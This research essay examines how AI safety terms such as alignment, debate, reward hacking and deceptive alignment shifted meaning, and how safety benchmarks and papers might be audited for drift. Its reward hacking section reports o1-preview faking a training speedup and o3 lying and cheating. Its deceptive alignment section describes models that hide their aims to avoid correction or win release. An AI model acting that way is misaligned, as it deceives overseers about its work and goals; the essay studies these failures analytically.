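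The label's breadth also let opponents of content moderation attack the whole field at once, which a narrower name might have prevented. But the damage to work on catastrophic risks seems limited so far. When the British and American governments dropped the word "safety", both said they would keep testing whether AI could help with biological and chemical weapons. The British government explicitly excluded bias, one of the later additions to the label.

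## Why meanings shift when a field adopts an idea

"Alignment" came to mean following instructions, and "debate" came to mean several models comparing answers. Nobody announced these changes, whereas ministers announced the new names of the British and American safety institutes. The meanings shifted through many separate choices, most of them reasonable for the people who made them. There were at least six causes, and several often acted at once. Critics of AI research, scholars of science and members of the effective altruism movement had already described most of these causes.

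### Stand-ins become the goal

Researchers who worry about systems that don't exist yet can't experiment on them, so they pick a present-day task that resembles the future problem in some respect and publish how well a method does on it. Other researchers try to beat that result, and the easiest way may be to exploit a difference between that task and the future problem.

Research on summarising Reddit posts is a partial example of this shift. Stiennon and colleagues meant it as a step towards tasks that people can't judge, but they supervised contractors more closely, which relied on researchers being able to judge the summaries themselves. The closer supervision made the method readier for OpenAI's products but wouldn't help with those harder tasks.

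The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating any improvement, however small, as progress towards a distant goal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) repeats a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart with a monkey that gets closer to the moon by climbing a tree. But first steps sometimes do lead where people hope. Mitchell lists GPT-3 among the advances that people had hailed in this way, and developers have since built far more capable models by extending the same approach. A proxy also doesn't have to replace the goal. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind calls its practical problems "proxy tasks" and explains what they are proxies for.

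### Benchmarks reward the part that has a score

AI researchers used to name parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) called such names "wishful mnemonics". If a programmer calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, both readers and the programmer may assume that it understands something. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince people that it carries out some part of understanding.

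Mitchell points out that researchers name benchmarks in the same hopeful way. They start with a broad aim, such as getting machines to read, then build a test of one small part of reading and name it after the whole skill. Researchers compete on the test, a model eventually beats the human score, and newspapers report that computers are overtaking people at reading.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) warned that such shifts in meaning can hide a lack of progress. "Reading comprehension" had been a grand challenge of AI, but by 2018 it meant making accurate predictions on particular datasets. They cite an analysis of one dataset of questions about news articles, in which 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. They also describe how fairness researchers borrowed "disparate impact", a complex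 legal doctrine, as a name for simple statistics, which could give policymakers the impression that fairness was easy to build in.

Much of the research on debate now aims at accuracy, probably in part because accuracy is easy to score. McDermott's advice to replace suggestive names with meaningless ones like G0034 also works on "alignment". If Meta had reported that G0034 increased hearts by 28%, readers would not have mistaken the result for news about controlling AI.

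Scoring isn't a problem in itself, though. Elasky and colleagues scored how well weak judges recognise a stronger model's mistakes, which is close to debate's original purpose. A benchmark shifts a term's meaning when it measures something easier than its name suggests and people forget the difference.

### Companies keep what improves the product

A technique that might one day prevent a catastrophe may also do something customers notice today. A company that adopts it will put most of its engineers and computing power into the second use because it brings in money. If many companies do this, most work under the technique's name will be product development, even if nobody argued against the original purpose.

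RLHF is the clearest example, since companies could use it to build better chatbots without touching amplification or debate.

Investors may add to the pressure. Lipton and Steinhardt report that, in Lipton's experience, investors are sometimes drawn to start-ups whose research has had press coverage, and that the press likes research described in human terms. They say they can't easily tell whether loose language attracted the investors or the investors encouraged it.

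Companies pay for some work that customers never see, such as Anthropic's search for signs that its models are aware of a grader. Commercial interest therefore seems to change the balance of the work without eliminating the original kind. It also can't explain every case, since the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" broadened largely among academics, who had little to sell.

### A popular label spreads to existing work

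Researchers drop a label when it stops attracting funding. In 1984 McDermott imagined a collapse in AI funding after which everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Funding did collapse a few years later, and Mitchell recalls being told to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications when she finished her doctorate in 1990. Machine learning researchers often took care to distinguish their field from AI, until deep learning's success after about 2010 made the older term attractive again.

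When a label becomes popular, researchers already doing related work adopt it to reach students and funders, so it comes to cover aims that its inventors never had. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why "mechanistic interpretability" appeals to established language researchers: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

Suppose 50 people use a label for work meant to prevent an AI takeover, and 200 others who do related work for other reasons start using it too. The share of people using the label who have the original aim falls from 100% to 20%, even though nobody has changed their aims and there is just as much work on the original problem as before. Anyone who counted papers would see what looks like dilution.

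It is still uncertain how much of the change in "mechanistic interpretability" was relabelling, but a loss of funding may provide a test. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that people worried about catastrophe may eventually lose faith in the field and withdraw some of its funding, while other researchers carry on. If those researchers also kept the name, money would look less important as an explanation for the change.

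### Advocates broaden a term to win allies

*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines how people with different aims cooperated at a natural history museum in Berkeley, which the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander founded in 1908. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to learn how the environment shapes evolution. He needed specimens from amateur collectors and hired hands, and support from university administrators. They all had their own reasons for taking part.

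"Boundary objects" connected the groups. These are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but definite enough for all of them to recognise, such as a species of bird or the terrain of California. People define such an object loosely when they use it together and much more tightly in their own work. Star and Griesemer concluded that people can cooperate without agreeing.

"AI safety" worked in much the same way after 2015, when it came to cover both office robots and human extinction. Earlier sociologists, including Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, had described how a scientist wins allies by reinterpreting the allies' concerns to fit the scientist's own programme. Star and Griesemer added that the allies do the same thing at the same time. Safety researchers could present reward hacking as an engineering problem to get engineers to work on it, and engineers could use "safety"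 as a name for the engineering they already did.

Founders don't always lose their aim in this way. The Berkeley museum remained a research institution, and in the 1980s its staff still proudly pointed out the notice on the front door that there were no public exhibits. Grinnell had given his collectors precise rules for collecting and describing specimens, so what they brought back was useful to his research whatever their motives. He and Alexander also ran the museum. Nobody has that kind of control over how a phrase is used, and the 2015 open letter on AI contained nothing like Grinnell's rules.

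### Newcomers learn the method without the reason

The paper that introduces a method has to explain why anyone should want it. Once the method is familiar, later papers can cite the original in a line and go straight to the details. Newcomers who learn the method from these later papers never come across the reason for it, so they don't mention it in their own.

Lipton and Steinhardt give an example unrelated to safety. In mathematics, "deconvolution" means undoing a convolution, an operation that blends neighbouring values. The first deep-learning paper to use the word used it in this sense, but later researchers applied it to any network containing a certain operation that enlarges an image, whether or not the network undid a convolution. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that authors who don't know the earlier terminology are more likely to redefine it, though experienced authors do so too.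 Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides to interpretability research on language models often begin in 2021 or 2022, which leaves out at least five years of earlier work.

The effective altruism movement worried about a similar loss in its own ideas. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, compared it to the children's game in which a whispered message gets garbled as it passes down a line. His main example was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. The case for it involves questions such as who would otherwise have taken the job, and supporters had set it out in a 15-page journal article and a 100-page thesis. Newspapers shortened it to headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

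Vaughan judged a medium by four things: how many ideas it can carry, how deeply it can treat them, whether it allows useful feedback, and whether people in that setting are willing to change their minds. A political quarrel on Twitter fails on all four, while a long conversation does well. Vaughan also described how an idea might be diluted. A "high impact" cause meant one that was large, neglected and solvable, with strong arguments or evidence behind it, but the phrase might come to mean any cause with some evidence and a plausible remedy. He was unsure whether this was a serious danger.

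The model doesn't quite predict how ideas about alignment drifted. Vaughan regarded academic papers as a high-fidelity medium, yet much of the drift occurred in them. A paper can pass on a method exactly without passing on the method's purpose, as happened with RLHF.

High fidelity also has a drawback. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a reply on the movement's forum that is mainly about social media, argues that advocates who avoid a medium because it distorts ideas leave a gap for other people's versions to fill. Something similar happened when mechanistic interpretability researchers published mostly on their own forums, where many language researchers didn't see their work.

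Ignorance can't be the whole explanation in any case, since Christiano and Leike helped to write the InstructGPT paper.

### Reward hacking

Some ideas from the same community changed much less, even though these causes seem strong. One is reward hacking, which Amodei and colleagues illustrated in 2016 with a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. DeepMind (2020) called the same failure "specification gaming" and defined it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It had collected about 60 examples.

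*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguished the true reward, which measures what people want, from the proxy reward, which the system receives. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. Suppose a cleaning robot's proxy reward is 8 when it cleans the office well and 10 when it covers its camera, while the true rewards are 10 and 0. Switching from cleaning to covering the camera raises the proxy reward by 2 and lowers the true reward by 10, so this proxy is hackable. The definition applies equally to a toy robot and a superintelligence, so researchers can work on either without changing the meaning. A 2026 lecture at the University of Illinois still taught the term in much the same sense.

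The meaning has started to widen, however. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, separates two things that people now call by this name:

- Misspecified-reward exploitation happens in training. A model learns behaviour that its developers didn't want because the reward function scores it highly. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting bonuses.
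- Task gaming happens when a model cheats on a task that somebody gives it in words. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, the model had the script copy a reference model and add random noise, to make it look as if training had taken place.

METR's evaluation didn't reward o1-preview for anything. METR acknowledges this in a footnote, quoted in a reader's comment on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, but follows common usage and calls the model's cheating "reward hacking" anyway. It suggests that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Byrnes wondered why everyone was calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking" when the term refers to getting a high training reward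 in an unwanted way.

The distinction matters because the two problems can have different remedies. If a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating, developers can fix the rewards. But models have also learned to cheat from documents about reward hacking, and even from training in which every reward was correct. The wider usage has also caused a misunderstanding. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained model will make reward its goal. Some readers later thought that cases of reward hacking refuted this, and he replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that his argument had never been about specification gaming.

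Still, this shift is small compared with the change in "debate", because in both senses a system scores well without doing what people wanted, and researchers want to stop it. The o3 experiments suggest that the two senses may also be converging, since a model that tries to please its grader could cheat during and after training for the same reason.

### Deceptive alignment

Researchers coined "deceptive alignment" in 2019 for a model that behaves well in training in order to hide its real aims. It might do this to keep those aims from being changed, or to get released so that it can pursue them. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* (Byrnes, 2024) contrasts this with ordinary deception. Suppose developers give an AI a real bank account and reward it whenever the balance goes up. It might learn to send fraudulent emails full of deliberate lies. But it isn't hiding anything from its developers,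 and it could do all this without knowing that it is an AI in training.

Confusing deceptive alignment with deception in general can cause needless disagreement. Byrnes cites estimates from under 1% to roughly 25% for the likelihood of deceptive alignment by default, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wondered why the figure wasn't 99%. Byrnes thinks, but isn't certain, that Mowshowitz meant deception in general, which Byrnes himself expects from powerful AI unless developers take specific steps against it.

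Specialists have been careful about the definition of deceptive alignment. When one reader told Byrnes that his wording was too narrow, he edited it. Another insisted on keeping to the 2019 paper, which didn't require the model to understand its situation so fully, and a third listed cases that don't count. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines the two terms separately and considers only a model's highest-level goals, which stay the same across contexts. A model that lies because of a goal in its prompt therefore wouldn't qualify. Even so, one commenter applied the term to deception after training has ended, and others preferred "scheming". They disagreed about which cases the concept covers, but they all had the same danger in mind.

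### What might have protected them

A meaning may be easier to keep fixed when people can point to examples, when no company can sell the idea for another purpose, or when its early advocates are still there to correct mistakes. The table compares the two terms with three ideas that changed more.

| Idea | Could researchers demonstrate it early on? | Was there a product use for it? | Did early advocates stay involved? | What happened to the meaning |
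|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Yes, in games and simulated robots | No, it is a fault to remove | Yes | Mostly stable, with some recent widening |
| Deceptive alignment | No | No | Yes | Mostly stable among specialists |
| RLHF | Yes | Yes, better chatbots | Yes | The danger and the standard of success changed |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes, in small circuits | Little at first | Yes | Widened to work with other aims |
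| Debate | Only in simple tests | Yes, more accurate answers | Yes | Mostly a different aim |

Early advocates stayed involved in all five cases, so their presence can't be enough to keep a meaning from shifting. What they did may matter more. Byrnes and Turner corrected other people's usage, whereas Christiano gave up the general word "alignment" and used "intent alignment" for his own idea. But correction doesn't always work, since METR understood the narrower meaning of reward hacking and still used the wider one.

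An idea doesn't seem to need a demonstration to keep its meaning, since deceptive alignment kept its meaning for years without a clear real example. A demonstration isn't enough either. RLHF worked from the start, but its meaning still shifted, and the success of the early demonstrations made it more attractive to people who wanted it for other purposes.

The lack of a product use is the explanation that fits best. The timing of the change in "reward hacking" also fits, because people began using the term more loosely once models were cheating on the kind of coding work that customers pay for. But the meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" widened without much help from products, so other causes can be enough.

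The table can't rule out another explanation, which is that names for failures keep their meanings better than names for methods. Reward hacking and deceptive alignment are failures, while RLHF, mechanistic interpretability and debate are methods. People can use a method for a new purpose and keep its name, but the name of a failure already indicates what people want to prevent. Hardly anyone wants to sell a failure, so terms for failures nearly always lack a product use, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

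Two stable terms are too few to separate these explanations. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, and the table contains only three of those combinations if "little at first" counts as a no and "only in simple tests" counts as a yes. The stable cases aren't independent, because both terms belong to the same small community and some people, including Byrnes, defend both. They are also in the comparison because they kept their meaning, so it is easy to mistake something they share for the cause.

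The term "deceptive alignment" may have had less opportunity to change meaning, since few people outside the field use it. Ordinary technical words such as "deconvolution" also change meaning, so we would need to know how often machine learning terms keep theirs when nobody tries to protect them. The most informative case would be a method that companies profit from and that most of its users still use to address the danger its inventors had in mind.

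## How to measure the distance between current work and the first aim

Finding a profitable method that most people still use for its original purpose would require measuring how much of the work under its name still has that purpose. Comparing individual papers can show that a meaning changed somewhere, but not how far the change has spread. Researchers have mapped who works with whom and tested what safety benchmarks measure, and both kinds of study help a little. A more direct approach would be to sample papers and classify them by their authors' stated aims.

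### Why counting papers isn't enough

Counting the papers that use a word is easy, but it only measures the word's popularity. A paper that uses "debate" counts the same whether its authors want to supervise a superhuman system or raise a score on school mathematics. The count can also miss people who kept the original aim but switched to a narrower term.

Even finding papers on the right subject is difficult. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. The safety list included "testing" and "validation", which could appear in almost any machine learning paper. When they tried the lists on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of the papers they should have excluded. For ethics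 the figures were 80% and 56%. The full search produced 11,831 matches, and a language model then read their titles and abstracts and rejected nearly half, leaving 6,442.

The number of papers that passed both filters rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. But the instructions to the language model used a paper on reducing harmful content from language models as an example of AI safety. By that standard, a paper on stopping a chatbot from swearing counts as much as one on preventing an AI takeover, so the count could keep rising even if the field abandoned its first aim completely.

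### Who works with whom

To find out how separate AI safety and AI ethics are, Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship rather than citations, because co-authors must engage with each other's work, while people cite papers for many reasons. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of 200 AI safety papers, also uses co-authorship because it is easier to interpret.

Roytburg and Miller called an author a safety or ethics specialist if all the keywords in that author's papers came from one list, and "mixed" otherwise. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

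The 83.1% figure seems to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. Safety specialists had 73.5% of their links with each other, and ethics specialists had 68.2%. These percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety specialists, there were 77 between two ethics specialists and 36 between the fields. Links within a field are therefore 177 out of 213, which already gives 83.1% without counting any links to mixed authors. Specialists do favor their own field, since only about half of these links would stay within a field if they chose partners without regard to it. But the figure doesn't mean that four out of five of all collaborations stay within a field.

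Some of the other evidence for a split is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. Roytburg and Miller took this as a sign that the connection is fragile, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. They also found that chains of five links or fewer connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels. But the figure for pairs within ethics was only 15.0%, so ethics specialists were slightly closer to safety specialists than to each other.

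Two groups can be clearly separated without having conflicting aims, since they may just have different training or work on different problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for conflict directly. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and had a language model score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Only 32 papers were confrontational, 59 built real connections between the fields, and 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without much contact between them. The other 95.4% were "disengaged". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

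Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on image classifiers gets the same low score whether the researchers who wrote it reject AI ethics or have never had a reason to mention it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and the difficulty of learning what people value. Researchers from the two fields seem to cooperate and argue over much the same subject, since methods for learning human preferences came up in about a quarter of the papers that connected the fields and over a third of the confrontational ones, but in only a tenth of the disengaged ones.

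Both studies treat safety as a single group, which is their main limitation for measuring drift. A co-authorship network built around a founding paper would be more useful, because it could show whether the people using a method learned it from those who proposed it. That would help to distinguish drift from two traditions sharing a name. The network still couldn't show whether the people using the method kept its original aim. Christiano and Leike helped to write both the 2017 backflip paper and the InstructGPT paper, so the network would place those papers close together, even though the danger and the standard of success had changed between them.

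### What safety benchmarks measure

Benchmarks are evidence of what researchers count as success. If a model can do better on a safety benchmark just by being more capable, researchers may report progress on safety when they have only built a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing* and made the first large attempt to measure how far benchmarks allow it.

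They began with 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the scores on a common scale, they combined them into one capabilities score per model, a weighted sum that gives more weight to the tests that best separate strong models from weak ones. (Technically, it is the first principal component of the scores.) This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

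ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety benchmark. Two models' ranks differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for exactly opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

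Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark so that higher meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Alignment with human preferences (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
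| Robustness to altered or misleading text (three tests) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (three tests) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

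For comparison, pairs of ordinary capabilities tests had an average correlation of 0.68. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities. More capable models were more sycophantic, meaning they were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. They also scored worse on the weapons benchmark, which is less surprising because it counts knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security as unsafe, and more capable models know more.

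The formula used can matter as much as the property being measured. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the score also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

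For scalable oversight, the correlation of 0.78 shows that a high GPQA score isn't evidence of progress, but it doesn't make every experiment that uses GPQA a capabilities experiment. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions. Having a model answer them directly tests its knowledge, but in a debate experiment, researchers instead use questions like these to measure how much a weak judge improves with help. Ren and colleagues make a better argument for drift when they observe that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" for methods of improving mathematics performance.

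### Is a correlated benchmark still worth improving?

One reply to Ren and colleagues is that a benchmark can correlate with capabilities and still measure something people need. People don't want a model to repeat medical myths, even if the next model will repeat fewer. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers have limited time and should spend it on problems that making models larger won't solve. Their argument assumes that larger models will keep improving on the other problems and that waiting for this does little harm.

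The correlation may also arise because more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have had more safety research to draw on, as a reader commented under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). Safety work could then explain some of the apparent effect of capabilities. And if developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the negative correlation for weapons could turn positive without any change to the benchmark. A co-author agreed that the correlations depend on the models sampled and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that will persist. The post itself noted that TruthfulQA had tracked capabilities less closely among weaker models.

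Later studies support the warning about labels but make it harder to draw conclusions from any single correlation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly. Capabilities benchmarks usually did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Some pairs of tests for bias or for refusing harmful requests had correlations near or below zero.

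BBQ, a widely used test of bias, shows how a benchmark can measure something other than what it is meant to measure. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

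Desai and colleagues also compared the effects of grading method and concept in part of their data. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge resembled each other more than benchmarks that tested the same concept did, so part of a correlation may come from the grading format. They add that low agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the tests are bad, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended, among other things, working out what such tests can and cannot measure.

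Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared a test of recognising unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents with a test of refusing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 0.9 in the five-model example is weaker evidence than it looks for the same reason, since five of the 120 possible rankings would give a correlation at least that high by chance.

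Wang and colleagues found that the link with capabilities also depended on how they scored the test. Models with more general knowledge were better at telling safe records from unsafe ones overall (0.71), but hardly better at recognising the safe ones (0.16). The benchmark's official score had a worse problem, because a program that called every record unsafe would get 0.69. That is higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could distinguish safe and unsafe records to some extent.

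Most importantly for drift, these correlations measure distance from capabilities rather than from the first aim. Bias benchmarks mostly have low correlations with capabilities, but they have little to do with an AI takeover. A good test of whether people could correct a very capable system might track capabilities for a while and still address the original danger. A high correlation is a reason to check whether ordinary progress now earns a safety label, but a low one doesn't show that researchers kept the original rationale.

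### What papers say they are for

The most direct method is to read papers that cite a founding text and record whether they keep its rationale. Nobody seems to have done this for a founding text in alignment, so what follows is a proposal. For debate, it might work like this:

1. List the papers that cite Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 proposal, and draw 200 at random from a recent year and 200 from an early period.
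2. Write the coding rules before reading the sample. A paper keeps the rationale if it aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check, and if its results bear on that aim.
3. Have two people code every paper separately, with the authors' names hidden.
4. Calculate how well the coders agree, then settle their disagreements and report both results.

By these rules, Elasky and colleagues' study of weak judges keeps the rationale. Du and colleagues' work on getting models to agree on better answers doesn't, although it discusses the 2018 paper. The coders should also record whether a paper uses the idea or only mentions it. The recommender-system paper that cites Irving in a passage on factual accuracy would count as a mention. *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1975 scheme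 that separated "organic" citations from "perfunctory" ones.

It would help to code the danger a paper describes separately from its standard of success. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a paper keeps the rationale if it opens with a paragraph about superhuman AI but reports only accuracy on arithmetic. For papers that cite a more general text on alignment, the three ideals that Jha and colleagues distinguish could serve as codes for the aim.

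Simple agreement between coders can be misleading when most papers get the same answer. Suppose each coder decides that 30 of the 200 papers keep the rationale, and they agree on 24 of these. They then disagree about 12 papers and agree about 188, or 94%. But two coders who each picked 30 papers at random would agree about 74.5% of the time, mostly because both would usually say no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement observed, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

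κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

If 30 of the 200 papers keep the rationale, the estimate is 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, so the true share is probably between 10% and 20%. Halving that range would take a sample of 800 papers.

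One such figure can't show drift, because the share may never have been higher, so the procedure also needs an early sample. If the share fell from 25% in the early sample to 15% in the recent one, the margin of error on that 10-point fall would be about 8 points either way, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall from 20% to 15% could easily be due to chance. A grantmaker who wanted to follow an idea could repeat the sample every few years.

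The margin doesn't cover the coders' mistakes. If they wrongly credit 5% of the papers that dropped the rationale, they add about 4 points to a true figure of 15%, however many papers they read. The same error rate would nearly triple a true figure of 3%.

Studies of other questions suggest that the coding would be feasible but difficult. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examines 100 highly cited machine learning papers, including how far each justified itself by a technical or a social problem. Two coders read 40% of them and reached a kappa of 0.61 on the values the papers expressed. For *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), five people coded the purpose of about 1,000 citations using written rules, and reached 0.596 on a similar statistic. *MultiCite* (2021), which covers 1,200 papers on computational linguistics, warns that a single measure of agreement is hard to produce when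 a citation can have several purposes and run over several sentences. Coders evidently agree much more easily on what a paper is about than on why it was written. Roytburg and Miller's two coders reached 0.925 when they only had to decide whether a paper was about safety or ethics.

A language model could do the first reading and make much larger samples practical, but people would still need to check its scores independently. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared their own scores with the model's, agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when persuaded, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, but the higher figures no longer show how well human and model scores agree when made separately. Coders should therefore finish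 scoring before they see the model's output.

Even perfect coding would measure only what authors say. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the causes of safetywashing, since researchers who want safety funding have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work. Other authors leave out a worry they have. Amodei and colleagues preferred not to discuss superintelligence in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a coder who looked only for the word "extinction" could have missed the paper's connection to that worry. Asking a few authors why they did the work would give some idea of how often either happens, though if a funder asked, they might repeat the answer they gave in the paper.

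The sample also leaves out papers that use an idea without citing its source. The paper in which models argue "tit for tat" never cited Irving, so it would not appear. A second sample, drawn from all papers that use "debate" for exchanges between AI systems, would include such work and show what the word now usually means. The citation sample is better for finding out what happened to the idea among people who had at least come across the original.

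## Whether dilution counts as success for the early funders

Suppose a grantmaker samples papers every few years and finds that most work on debate or human feedback no longer addresses the danger it was meant to reduce. Whether the early funders should be disappointed depends on what they were paying for. They published their reasons at the time, and some of their goals could be met even if the ideas changed meaning.

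### What the funders said they were paying for

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) invited proposals for a research programme funded by Elon Musk's $10 million. Projects had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. The institute gave priority to research that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then, including work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps. It wanted to fund research that was too long-term, speculative or "non-mainstream" to find money elsewhere, and expected that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for government or corporate research funding.

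In the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said he was "delighted to have helped the beneficial-AI movement go mainstream". The institute had awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, who had published 43 papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. A funder that supports research nobody else will pay for has succeeded once others start paying, but only if they pay for the same research.

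Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the programme, mainly to help the field grow, and found the results hard to assess for that reason. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, had explained this approach in a 2016 essay. He wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks of advanced AI, and thought this could be worthwhile even if their early work came to nothing. In 2017 the foundation gave two Berkeley professors about $1.45 million with similar goals. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* mentions attracting top researchers and training young ones, as well as making technical progress.

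In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, far more than it had given any other group working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which included a board seat for Karnofsky, who planned to encourage alignment research at OpenAI. It hoped that working closely with a leading laboratory would make AI risk research more legitimate and increase the amount done at OpenAI and elsewhere. It also expected the relationship to be worth more than any particular line of research, because it thought plans for more than ten years ahead were too unreliable. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

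Open Philanthropy was much more cautious with MIRI, where Soares and Fallenstein had written the 2014 agenda. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed MIRI's recent work, and Open Philanthropy concluded that the papers amounted to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations", rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. It said it made the grant because its assessment might be wrong, few other funders were likely to support such work, and MIRI deserved credit for describing the value alignment problem early and in detail.

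A year later, a respected machine-learning researcher praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, but it now saw a better case that such unusual research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable, and it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million. The three grants total $6.9 million, less than a quarter of what OpenAI received.

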